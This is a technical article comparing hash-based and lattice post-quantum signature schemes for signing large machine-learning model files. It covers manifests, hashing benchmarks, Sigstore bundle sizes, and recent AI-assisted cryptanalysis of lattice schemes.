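| Version | Message that the signer passes to the signing algorithm |
|---|---|
| Pure | a zero byte, the length of the context, the context, the content |
| Pre-hash | a one byte, the length of the context, the context, a code for the hash function, the digest of the content |

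The context is an optional label of up to 255 bytes. With SHA-256 and no context, the pre-hash message is 45 bytes long, whatever the size of the model. The first byte prevents anyone from presenting one kind of signature as the other. The verifier therefore has to know which version the publisher used, and NIST recommends using each key pair for only one version.

A manifest makes the pre-hash version unnecessary. A 140-gigabyte model with 28 weight files and a dozen smaller ones has a manifest of 40 entries. At roughly 150 bytes per entry, the manifest takes about 6 kilobytes, which the signer can read twice in a few microseconds. NIST generally prefers the pure version, and it describes hashing by the application, which is how a manifest is built, as an established way to handle large content.

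Whether the signer uses a manifest or the pre-hash version, R doesn't protect the digests of the weights, so the hash function used to compute them must itself resist collisions.

### How long the digests have to be

NIST requires the digests to be as strong against collisions as the signature is against forgery. A parameter set with n-byte hash values needs digests of at least 2n bytes:

| Security category | n (bytes) | Shortest digest (bytes) | Suitable hash functions |
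|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | SHA-256, or SHAKE128 with 32 bytes of output |
| 3 | 24 | 48 | SHA-384 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | SHA-512, or SHAKE256 with 64 bytes of output |

A publisher who signs a manifest of SHA-256 digests with SLH-DSA-256s gets a 29,792-byte signature, but an attacker can still find two files with the same digest by computing about 2^128 hashes. The same limit applies to ML-DSA-87, because it comes from the SHA-256 digests in the manifest.

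This limit matters only for files an attacker could influence before signing. Even then the search is infeasible, so SHA-256 is adequate unless a rule requires category 5 throughout.

Moving from SHA-256 to SHA-512 digests adds only 64 characters to each entry, or 2.6 kilobytes for 40 files. It may slow down hashing, though, because many processors have instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA-512. The OMS tool also offers BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, two fast hash functions that NIST has not approved. BLAKE2b can produce 64-byte digests, but BLAKE3 is designed for only 128 bits of collision strength, however long its output.

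### Signing a 140-gigabyte model

A publisher can estimate hashing time from the benchmarks in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. The developers signed models of different sizes on a server with 48 virtual processors. An 8-kilobyte model took 0.8 seconds, nearly all spent on fixed steps in Sigstore's signing process, such as contacting the certificate authority and the log. Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte language model, took 12.2 seconds. The extra 11.4 seconds correspond to a hashing speed of 1.23 gigabytes per second.

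At that speed, hashing 140 gigabytes takes 114 seconds. One 128s signature took 191 milliseconds on the AMD laptop, which adds 0.17% to the total. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 1.1 milliseconds and adds 0.001%.

The tool can also divide large files into shards and hash them on several processor cores at once. With shards of one gigabyte, Falcon-7B took 2.1 seconds, compared with one second for the 8-kilobyte model. At the other extreme, a machine with two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory took just over two minutes. The table applies these speeds to the 140-gigabyte model, using the laptop's signing times throughout:

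| Setup in the benchmark | Hashing speed (GB/s) | Time for 140 GB | Share of total, 128s | Share of total, ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 virtual processors | 0.11 | 20 minutes | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 48 virtual processors, no shards | 1.23 | 114 seconds | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 48 virtual processors, 1 GB shards | 12.7 | 11 seconds | 1.7% | 0.01% |

The developers ran each test only once, and the highest speed depends on a difference of 1.1 seconds between two rounded times, so it is approximate. Signing would also be slower on the small machine. At the speed of the Intel laptop, which has no SHA instructions, a 128s signature would take about 0.8 seconds, still less than 0.1% of the total time.

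Large models rarely reach the highest hashing speed because the disk can't supply data fast enough. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, hashed Llama 3.1 405B, whose files total 2.2 terabytes. Hashing took about 1,940 seconds (1.13 gigabytes per second) with nearly every shard size he tried. Shard size did matter for Falcon-7B, which fits in memory. The time fell from 10 seconds with 1-megabyte shards to 1.6 seconds with 2-gigabyte shards, then rose to 7.3 seconds with 10-gigabyte shards because there were too few shards to keep all the cores busy.

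Small shards also make the manifest much longer. For the Llama model, it grew from about 0.5 megabytes with 2-gigabyte shards to 700 megabytes with 1-megabyte shards. Pure SLH-DSA reads the manifest twice, so at 1.23 gigabytes per second, the larger one would add more than a second to signing. That is several times as long as the two million hash calls of a 128s signature take.

The signature also adds almost nothing to the model's size. A 128s signature is 7,856 bytes, about 0.000006% of a 140-gigabyte model, and an ML-DSA-44 signature is about 0.000002%. The 128s signature is slightly larger than the manifest it signs.

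A user loading the model has to hash the same 140 gigabytes, but verifying the signature then takes only about 0.2 milliseconds with 128s and 0.4 with ML-DSA-44. If a company starts 1,000 servers in a year and checks the model on each one, the servers spend a total of nearly 32 hours hashing files and a fifth of a second verifying 128s signatures. Making the checks faster therefore means speeding up the hashing, since the choice of signature algorithm barely affects the total.

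### When the signature takes longer than the hashing

Signing takes a larger share of the time for smaller files. If signing takes 0.2 seconds and the machine hashes T gigabytes per second, hashing and signing take equally long for a model of 0.2 × T gigabytes. That is about 250 megabytes at 1.23 gigabytes per second and 2.5 gigabytes at 12.7 gigabytes per second. With ML-DSA-44, the two steps take equally long at the lower hashing speed for a model of only 1.4 megabytes.

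Adapters are often well below this size. A common type, LoRA, represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 stores two matrices of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers. If the adapter changes two matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, it has 4.2 million numbers and takes 8.4 megabytes. Hashing this adapter takes about 7 milliseconds:

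| What the publisher signs | Size | Hashing at 1.23 GB/s | Signature's share, 128s | Signature's share, ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration file | 1 KB | under 1 microsecond | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| LoRA adapter | 8.4 MB | 7 milliseconds | 97% | 14% |
| BERT | 538 MB | 0.44 seconds | 30% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 14 GB | 11.4 seconds | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 114 seconds | 0.17% | 0.001% |

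The publisher of the adapter still waits only a fifth of a second, despite the high percentage. The fixed steps in Sigstore's signing process already take 0.8 to 1 second, so switching to 128s would lengthen the signing of a tiny model by about a quarter at most. Size is a clearer disadvantage, because the signature is nearly eight times as large as the 1-kilobyte configuration file. That file usually doesn't need its own signature, though, because it can share a manifest with the weights.

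### Hashing on graphics processors

Hashing takes most of the time for large models, so a faster way to hash them could make SLH-DSA's signing time noticeable again. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) hash the model on the GPU that runs it. They want to check a model every time it loads, since an attacker could have altered it on the model hub, in transit or on the user's disk. They report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. A conventional check also requires the weights to pass through main memory, whereas newer systems can load them directly from storage to the GPU.

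An ordinary SHA-256 digest is hard to compute in parallel, because hashing each block of the file requires the result from the block before. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block on its own GPU thread. It then combines the digests in pairs in a Merkle tree until one remains. The result differs from the SHA-256 digest of the file, so the publisher and user have to agree on the tree and the block size.

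PyTorch, the software that loads the model, scatters its layers across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

| Method | How it works | Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | copies all the layers into one continuous area before hashing | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | builds a separate tree for each layer and combines the roots | 54 MB |
| In-place | uses a lookup table to find each block where it already is | 54 MB |

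The in-place method was the fastest in most tests. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, its speed ranged from 11 times that of the CPU (for the small model GPT2 with SHA-256) to 269 times (for GPT2-XL with SHA-3). The 269 figure is partly due to the CPU's slowness at computing SHA-3. The CPU has special instructions for SHA-256, so the gain with that hash on this GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times across all three methods. On an A100, a data-centre GPU with faster memory, the gain with SHA-256 reached 52 times.

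Gan and Ghodsi also implemented lattice hashing, which adds the block digests together as lists of 16-bit numbers instead of joining them in a tree. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to ML-DSA.) The order of addition doesn't matter, which is useful for training data that a program reads in shuffled order. But they shortened the digest from the 2,048 bytes of Facebook's original design to 64 bytes, which makes the sum insecure. An attacker can prepare many variants of each block of an altered model and search for a selection whose digests add up to the genuine total. With a method that David Wagner published in 2002, this takes roughly 2^45 hashes for the million blocks of GPT2-XL, which is feasible. Sentry's Merkle trees are a safer choice for publishers.

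Sentry takes 8.94 milliseconds to sign a payload with one digest using ECDSA on the GPU. If the 26 seconds for GPT2-XL is for SHA-3, the slowest case, a 269-fold speedup would cut hashing to about 0.1 seconds. An SLH-DSA-128s signature would then take twice as long as hashing the model, and the break-even size would rise to around 17 gigabytes. The signing time affects only the publisher, because verification remains fast.

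Another drawback is that Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory, though a publisher can avoid this by sending the finished digest to wherever the key is normally kept. Sentry also checks only the weights that reach the GPU, so the tokenizer and configuration need a separate check. Some older weight files can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens them, before Sentry has checked anything.

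### One signature per checkpoint, layer or update

The time to make a 128s signature matters more when a publisher makes many of them, but even thousands add little. During training, developers regularly save the model's current state as a checkpoint. If they save a 140-gigabyte checkpoint every ten minutes for 60 days and sign each one, the 8,640 signatures take 27 minutes in total and occupy 68 megabytes. Hashing the checkpoints at 1.23 gigabytes per second takes more than 11 days, so hashing is again the step they would have to speed up.

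Signing individual layers is a different matter. ResNet152, the smallest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested, has 932 layers but takes only 270 megabytes:

| Method for ResNet152 | Signing time | Total size of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 128s, one signature per layer | 178 seconds | 7.3 MB |
| ML-DSA-44, one signature per layer | 1 second | 2.3 MB |
| 128s, one signature on a list of all layers | 0.2 seconds | 0.008 MB |

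Hashing the whole model takes only 0.2 seconds, so separate 128s signatures would multiply the total time several hundredfold. Signing one list avoids this and still lets users check each layer. Sentry produces such a list, which takes up 294 kilobytes for ResNet152.

A single list isn't possible in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and each sends an update to a central server every round. Each device has to sign its updates as it produces them, or an attacker could alter them on the way. *Enhancing Quantum Security over Federated Learning via Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) compares Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ in this setting across a range of models and tasks, and found Dilithium, the forerunner of ML-DSA, the most efficient.

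The choice between the two schemes mainly affects the devices. Suppose 100 devices with the processing power of a Raspberry Pi 4 take part in 500 rounds. With 128s, each device spends 19 minutes and 1,600 joules on signatures over the whole project, compared with about 10 joules for ML-DSA-44. The 2.3 seconds for a 128s signature are hardly noticeable in a round with ten minutes of training, but they would take up most of a round that lasts a few seconds. The server is no worse off with 128s, because an ordinary laptop can verify 100 signatures in about 0.02 seconds.

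Signature size matters only for short updates. The signature adds less than 0.1% to an 8.4-megabyte adapter but would nearly double an 8-kilobyte update. ML-DSA is therefore better suited to frequent signing on small devices. In *PQ-FLCom*, Castiglione, Loia and Nappi (2026) added ML-DSA to Flower, a widely used federated learning framework, and found the overhead acceptable, though they did not test SLH-DSA.

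### A fresh key for every signature

Some publishers use a new key for each model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default. The publisher's software logs in with an existing account, generates a key pair, and obtains a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software no longer needs the private key after signing, so the publisher has no long-term key to protect.

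Generating a key pair takes well under a millisecond with elliptic curves. With 128s, it takes 287,743 hash calls, or about 25 milliseconds on the AMD laptop, and adds 13% to the work of each signature. Software can avoid this extra work by keeping the top tree from key generation in memory, because signing needs the same tree.

Most of the overhead of a fresh key comes from the certificate and other evidence it needs. Users can't already know a key that the publisher created a minute before signing, so the bundle needs proof of whose key it was. The certificate expires within minutes, so the bundle also needs proof that the publisher signed before it expired.

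### Adding up a bundle

A bundle of this kind can contain five signatures. Besides the publisher's signature on the manifest, there is one from the certificate authority on the publisher's certificate and one from a timestamp service on the time of signing. The public log contributes the other two. It signs a receipt for the new entry, and it signs a checkpoint, the current root of the Merkle tree that holds all its entries. (This has nothing to do with the checkpoints of a training run.) The table shows the size in bytes if all the parties use the same algorithm:

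| Part of the bundle | ML-DSA-44 | ML-DSA-87 | 128s | 256s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest | 2,420 | 4,627 | 7,856 | 29,792 |
| Publisher's public key | 1,312 | 2,592 | 32 | 64 |
| Signature on the certificate | 2,420 | 4,627 | 7,856 | 29,792 |
| Timestamp signature | 2,420 | 4,627 | 7,856 | 29,792 |
| Log receipt | 2,420 | 4,627 | 7,856 | 29,792 |
| Log checkpoint | 2,420 | 4,627 | 7,856 | 29,792 |
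| Total | 13,412 | 25,727 | 39,312 | 149,024 |

With elliptic curves, the same parts take about 425 bytes. These totals exclude the manifest, the names in the certificate and the hashes that link the entry to the log's checkpoint. They also exclude the overhead of base64, which a Sigstore bundle uses to store binary data as text. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, which brings the 128s total to 52 kilobytes and the ML-DSA-44 total to 18 kilobytes.

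Repeated encoding can make a real bundle larger still. In *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (2026), Kevin Conner of Red Hat describes prototypes that start from a current bundle of about 6.5 kilobytes. Adding ML-DSA-87 signatures to the log's receipt and checkpoint, alongside the existing elliptic-curve ones, increases the bundle to 16.9 kilobytes. Adding an ML-DSA-87 key and signature to the certificate as well increases it to 43.6 kilobytes, although the certificate itself grows by only about 7 kilobytes.

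The likely reason is that the bundle contains the certificate twice. One copy is base64-encoded once, which multiplies its length by 4/3. The other is inside the log entry and is encoded three times, which multiplies its length by (4/3)³, or about 2.37. Each extra byte in the certificate therefore adds about 3.7 bytes to the bundle, so an extra 7.15 kilobytes would add about 26.5 kilobytes, close to the measured increase of 26.7.

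By the same arithmetic, replacing ML-DSA-87 with 128s in Conner's prototype would give a bundle of about 55 kilobytes. The increase is modest because the certificate contains a key as well as a signature, and the 128s key is much smaller. With ML-DSA-44, the bundle would be about 25 kilobytes.

All these sizes are negligible for a user who downloads 140 gigabytes. Even the 8.4-megabyte adapter grows by less than 1% with a 55-kilobyte bundle. Signature size and signing speed matter more for the services behind the bundle, because they sign for everyone. At 191 milliseconds per signature, one processor core can make about five 128s signatures a second, compared with roughly 900 for ML-DSA-44. A log with a million entries would need 7.9 gigabytes to store one 128s signature per entry, or 2.4 gigabytes with ML-DSA-44. Sigstore (2025) said it added ML-DSA to its bundle format before SLH-DSA because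 ML-DSA signatures are smaller.

Signing in batches would remove most of the extra time. In another of Conner's prototypes, the certificate authority collects up to 295 certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the root. Each certificate then needs about 100 bytes of hashes to prove its place in the tree, and the ML-DSA bundle shrinks to 15.1 kilobytes. With 128s, one core could issue about 1,500 certificates a second this way. But publishers would have to wait for a batch to fill, and every existing program that checks Sigstore bundles would need an update.

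## Choosing between a hash-based and a lattice signature

For a large model, the extra size and computing time of an SLH-DSA signature are negligible, so the choice between SLH-DSA and ML-DSA depends mainly on how far a publisher trusts lattice mathematics. Both schemes need a sound hash function. ML-DSA also needs two lattice problems to be hard, and in 2026 AI models found new ways to attack problems of this type.

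### The problem that protects an ML-DSA key

Linear equations are easy to solve, even with hundreds of unknowns, as long as they are exact. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026) gives a small example with errors. The secret numbers are a = 2 and b = 3, so 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14. If someone adds 1 to the first result and subtracts 1 from the second, an attacker who solves the altered equations gets a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. The attacker could still find these two secret numbers by trying small whole numbers. But nobody knows a fast way to find the secret when there are hundreds of unknowns and each altered result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number q. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE).

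An ML-DSA public key is a set of such equations:

t = A·s₁ + s₂

The matrix A and the vector t are public. The private key contains s₁ (the unknowns) and s₂ (the errors), whose entries all lie between −2 and 2 in ML-DSA-44. The whole-number combinations of A's columns, plus any multiples of q, form a regular grid of points called a lattice. The vector t lies very close to one of these points, and an attacker who wants the private key has to find that point in 1,024 dimensions.

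A matrix of this size would normally have about a million independent entries. ML-DSA builds it from square blocks with 256 rows. Each column of a block is the previous column shifted down one place, with the last entry moved to the top and its sign reversed, so the first column determines the whole block. The 16 blocks in ML-DSA-44 have only 4,096 independent entries in total. Lattices with this structure are called module lattices, and the corresponding problem is Module-LWE. The block size, 256, is the ring degree n, and the number of blocks along a side is the rank k.

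ML-DSA's lattice structure allows short keys and fast arithmetic. NIST therefore expected ML-DSA to become its main signature scheme for general use, according to Perlner's *FIPS 204 Status Update*. However, an attacker might also be able to exploit this structure.

### How ML-DSA signs

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies signing as a loop:

1. The signer picks a random vector y, the mask, and computes A·y. He keeps only the high-order part of each entry and calls the result w.
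2. He hashes the message together with w to get a challenge c. In ML-DSA-44, the challenge has 39 entries equal to 1 or −1, and the other 217 are zero.
3. He computes his answer, z = y + c·s₁.
4. If the answer could reveal something about the private key, he discards it and starts again with a new mask. Otherwise he publishes c, z and a few bits that help the verifier with rounding.

The verifier computes A·z − c·t, which equals A·y − c·s₂. Since c·s₂ is small, the high-order part of the result is still w. The verifier hashes w with the message and checks that the hash equals c.

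He also checks that the entries of z are small. Without this check, anyone could calculate a suitable z by ordinary algebra. Finding a small one without the private key means finding a short vector in a module lattice. This is called Module-SIS, and it is the second problem that ML-DSA needs to be hard. A forger can't choose z first and work backwards to w, because the challenge depends on a hash of w.

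To illustrate step 4 with single numbers, suppose the mask is a random number from −100 to 100, and c·s₁ is between −6 and 6. From an answer of 104, an observer can infer that c·s₁ is at least 4. Enough such answers would eventually reveal the key, so the signer discards any answer outside the range −94 to 94. For any value of c·s₁, exactly one mask produces each answer within that range, so every answer is equally likely and reveals nothing about the secret. Gärtner (2024) notes in *Improved Rejection Sampling for Compact Lattice Signatures* that this method works only if the answers are spread widely enough, which limits how short the signatures can be.

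In ML-DSA-44, z has 1,024 entries, the masks go up to about 131,072, and an entry of c·s₁ is at most 39 × 2 = 78. All the entries pass with a probability of about e^(−1024 × 78 / 131072), or 54%. A similar check on the rounding passes 43% of the time. Together they accept about 23.5% of attempts, so the signer needs 4.25 attempts on average:

| Parameter set | Grid of blocks | Ring degree | Average attempts |
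|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 4 × 4 | 256 | 4.25 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 × 5 | 256 | 5.1 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 8 × 7 | 256 | 3.85 |

Anyone who could solve Module-LWE quickly could compute a publisher's private key from the public one. SLH-DSA has no equivalent risk, because its public key contains only a random seed and a hash value.

### How FN-DSA differs

FN-DSA, the standard NIST is preparing from Falcon, uses a lattice differently. The signer's secret is two polynomials with small coefficients, f and g, and the public key is g divided by f, with remainders taken as before. Recovering f and g from the quotient is called the NTRU problem. The signer can use f and g to compute a set of short vectors that generate the lattice, whereas everyone else can derive only long ones.

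The signer hashes the message to a point in space and uses his secret short vectors to find a nearby lattice point. The signature is the difference between the two points, and the verifier checks that it is short. The signer chooses among nearby lattice points at random, following a bell-shaped distribution, because if he always chose in the same way, his signatures would gradually reveal the shape of his secret vectors.

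The usual method for this step needs floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement safely because rounding can vary between machines. ML-DSA doesn't need floating-point arithmetic, which Perlner lists as an advantage, although ML-DSA's signatures are larger.

In August, *Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) still described FIPS 206, the number reserved for FN-DSA, as a future standard. At the end of November, cryptographers reviewing the lattice standards listed only ML-DSA and the related key-exchange standard, ML-KEM. A publisher who signs with Falcon now may therefore have to replace the signatures if the final standard differs.

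### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

An internal Claude model discovered a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of module lattices, and Anthropic published it on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had shared its results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). They published their view on the same day as the algorithm, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

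For a module lattice of rank k and ring degree n, the running time is roughly n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some power of the rank. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial: slower than any fixed power of n, but far faster than exponential. The table compares how the two kinds of growth affect the exponent, leaving out the factor for the rank:

| Ring degree n | Exponent of 2 for 2^n | Exponent of 2 for n^(log₂ n) |
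|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 64 |
| 512 | 512 | 81 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 400 |

The last column leaves out the factor for the rank, which multiplies the exponent, so it doesn't give the cost of an attack. CIRG optimised the algorithm with help from AI models and estimated that breaking ML-DSA-44, the smallest ML-DSA parameter set, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The factor for the rank, together with the constants, must therefore be well above 15. By comparison, NIST designed ML-DSA-44 to be at least as hard to break as finding a SHA-256 collision, which takes about 2^128 evaluations. The older attacks would take far fewer operations than this algorithm, but they are still infeasible.

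NIST also didn't scale ML-DSA in the direction in which the new algorithm is fast. ML-DSA's stronger parameter sets have more blocks of the same size, whereas FN-DSA goes from a ring degree of 512 to 1,024 at a fixed rank. CIRG's estimate doesn't cover FN-DSA, which is a reason to be more cautious about it. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) includes FN-DSA among the schemes whose key strengths cryptographers should reassess, but stresses that the results don't break any of them.

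Early reactions differed because some people described the theory and others the practical risk. Before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that these lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers (Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*). He later added that the running time is also exponential in a power of the rank, so the effect on real schemes depends on whether anyone can improve that part (quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, described the damage to the mathematics as slight. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimated that the algorithm would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

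Anthropic said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. That seems a fair summary. The algorithm does not let an attacker forge an ML-DSA signature, even with a quantum computer. But it shows that the structure of module lattices can help an attacker, and CIRG expects improvements soon.

In August, Daniel Simon had announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm could not work and that no change to the analysis could fix it (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). Anthropic's result is more modest than Simon's claim, and nobody has refuted it.

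CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, since quantum computers could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It advises adopters of the lattice standards to use the highest security level their application allows, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to make each scheme easy to replace. Ryan tells people already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to cause harm than the new algorithm. He expects that establishing what the results mean for the standards will take weeks or months.

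In 2022, Aaronson asked why NIST chose structured lattices. He would have accepted larger keys in return for unstructured lattices, which give an algorithm less to exploit. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. SLH-DSA makes a similar trade-off, accepting larger signatures in return for less structure to exploit. Its standard is finished, so publishers can already use it.

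### Attacks that need no quantum computer

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October also led to new classical attacks on structured lattices. CIRG describes these attacks as only slightly faster than exponential.

Smart (2026) works through one of them in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. He credits the text to ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting". The attack translates an LWE problem into a network of true-or-false conditions and solves it with the methods behind the refutation. In the basic case, with a ring of degree n, the attack takes roughly 2^(N/√(log N)) time, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent, where N is n times the number of bits needed to handle the errors.

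For a single block with n = 256, a secret of zeros and ones, and errors from −2 to 2, five bits are enough, so N = 1,280. With the omitted constant set to 1, the exponent is about 400. Trying every possible secret takes only 2^256 attempts, so the new method is slower, even for a problem much smaller than ML-DSA. Smart presents the derivation for mathematical review, not as a practical attack, and finds that the methods start to help only at astronomical sizes.

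There is a similar result for unstructured lattices. In September, before the refutation, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proved that an ordinary computer can solve some versions of LWE in about 2^(c·n/ln ln n) steps, for some constant c. The divisor ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.9 at n = 1,024 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000. Hu's analysis doesn't directly cover Module-LWE, because it requires the entries of A to be independent.

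These algorithms don't change the estimated strength of ML-DSA, but they undermine the idea that its security must grow exponentially with the size of the lattice. A publisher who relies on one ML-DSA signature for 15 years is relying partly on nobody improving these algorithms.

### The break of HAWK

An AI system has broken HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, at its proposed sizes. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature standards and had withstood two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

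HAWK relies on a different problem from ML-DSA. Its public key is a disguised description of the simplest possible lattice, the grid of whole-number points, and the private key removes the disguise. ML-DSA has no such disguise, so the attack doesn't carry over. The break is still relevant to how much weight a publisher should give years of review. Cryptographers have studied Dilithium, the forerunner of ML-DSA, since 2017 and SHA-256 since 2001, both longer than they have studied HAWK, but human experts did most of that review without tools of this kind.

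Other AI results have mostly affected designs built on top of hard problems. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose many attacks and kept only those that passed exact tests. They broke eight published constructions, including a lattice voting protocol meant to stop voters from proving how they voted. In every case, the fault lay in the construction, not in the hard problem it relied on. ML-DSA was not one of the eight. Their results suggest that a simple design is valuable whichever hard problem it uses. SLH-DSA has also had a fault of this kind, in the way its strongest parameter sets used SHA-256.

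### Why Valsorda and Denis chose differently

In October, Valsorda recommended ML-DSA-44 to developers who don't have to follow special rules. He stuck with ML-DSA in December, after the lattice results and the NSA advisory. He argued that if the NSA had a new concern about ML-DSA, it would hardly urge everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography and mention the largest parameter sets only in a footnote. He also found Anthropic's algorithm reassuring, because it shows that AI companies are examining the lattice standards "and this is the best they found".

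Anthropic's account supports him to some extent, since the company told CIRG that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. But that finding is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the company looked. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Until they do, the argument supports using ML-DSA over the next few years more strongly than it supports using it for a key that nobody can replace.

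Valsorda was also writing for developers of many kinds of software. Web servers, for example, send several signatures with each new connection, so an extra 5 kilobytes per signature is a serious drawback. Cloudflare divides the post-quantum schemes into specialists, which do very well on some measures and badly on others, and generalists such as ML-DSA, which have no severe weakness. A general recommendation will favour a generalist, but a publisher signing one manifest for a 140-gigabyte model gains little from that balance.

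Denis had the narrower task of choosing a scheme for Minisign. Its users don't choose algorithms or parameters, so he had to pick one scheme that would stay secure for a long time. He chose SLH-DSA partly because its public key is as short as an Ed25519 key. Written as text, a 32-byte key takes 44 characters, short enough to paste into a web page or configuration file, while an ML-DSA-44 key takes about 1,750. He also values SLH-DSA's short, simple code, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes. He considers its slowness negligible for software updates.

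Denis chose SLH-DSA for Minisign but would have preferred FAEST, a candidate with smaller signatures that also relies only on symmetric cryptography. NIST will accept changes to FAEST until August 2027, and a late change would have left Minisign with a scheme that nobody else used. The NSA advisory made waiting seem irresponsible to him, and he writes that he might have chosen differently with more time.

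Choosing ML-DSA in one case and SLH-DSA in another is consistent, because the choice depends on how easily someone can replace the algorithm. Valsorda generally advises making sure that you can update things, and with ML-DSA this is the main protection against an unexpected discovery. A Minisign user who prints a public key in a manual or builds it into a program can't easily update it. Model publishers often have the same problem, because they can't make every user stop trusting an old key.

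### What governments allow

CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, allows only ML-DSA for general-purpose signatures, which rules out SLH-DSA. It allows only the largest parameter set, ML-DSA-87, because, as Valsorda explains, the list aims for 256-bit strength throughout. Lang (2026), a member of Red Hat's cryptography team, counts the exclusion of SLH-DSA among the outside requirements that companies can't ignore.

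CNSA 2.0 excludes SLH-DSA but approves LMS and XMSS, the stateful hash-based schemes, for signing software and firmware, so the exclusion doesn't mean that the NSA distrusts hash functions. LMS and XMSS rely on the same kind of assumption as SLH-DSA and have shorter signatures, but the signer must never lose track of which keys have been used.

Civilian US agencies have more choice, since both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are NIST standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's final plan for phasing out the older algorithms. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

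The German and French authorities have been more cautious about lattices. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, advised in the 2025 edition of its technical guideline TR-02102-1 that users combine ML-DSA with an established algorithm such as an elliptic-curve signature. France's ANSSI took the same position in its 2023 paper on the post-quantum transition. Both agencies accept hash-based signatures, including SLH-DSA, without a second algorithm because cryptographers understand hash functions well.

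The reasoning behind this advice has held up better than the specific combination of algorithms. If an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves exists, adding Ed25519 or P-256 to ML-DSA provides little extra protection. A publisher following the guidance with an elliptic curve should now use at least P-384, and only as a temporary measure.

### Signing with both

A publisher can sign the same manifest with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and tell users to accept it only if both signatures verify. With ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-128s, this hybrid takes 12,483 bytes and hardly more signing time than SLH-DSA alone. The table shows whether an attacker can get an altered model accepted after various failures:

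| What goes wrong | ML-DSA alone | SLH-DSA alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone learns to solve Module-LWE | yes | no | no |
| Someone finds a serious flaw in the design of SLH-DSA | no | yes | no |
| Software accepts false ML-DSA signatures because of a bug | yes | no | no |
| Software accepts false SLH-DSA signatures because of a bug | no | yes | no |
| Someone steals one of the private keys | yes, if ML-DSA | yes, if SLH-DSA | no |
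| Someone finds second preimages for the manifest's digests | yes | yes | yes |

A publisher who signs with ML-DSA can remove the dependence on lattices by adding SLH-DSA. Adding ML-DSA to SLH-DSA achieves less, because a broken hash function would leave the files in the manifest open to tampering anyway. It still protects against a flaw specific to SLH-DSA, a software bug, or a stolen key, though it helps against theft only if the publisher keeps the two keys in separate places.

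All this works only if the user's software requires both signatures. If it accepts either one, an attacker who breaks ML-DSA can delete the SLH-DSA signature and forge the other, so the hybrid is only as strong as the weaker scheme. Users therefore have to trust the two keys as a pair from the start. A note in the manifest saying there should be two signatures isn't enough, because a forger can leave it out.

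A hybrid also has practical drawbacks. The publisher has two keys to protect, and if it loses either one, it can't sign new releases that users will accept. The user's software needs twice as much signature code.

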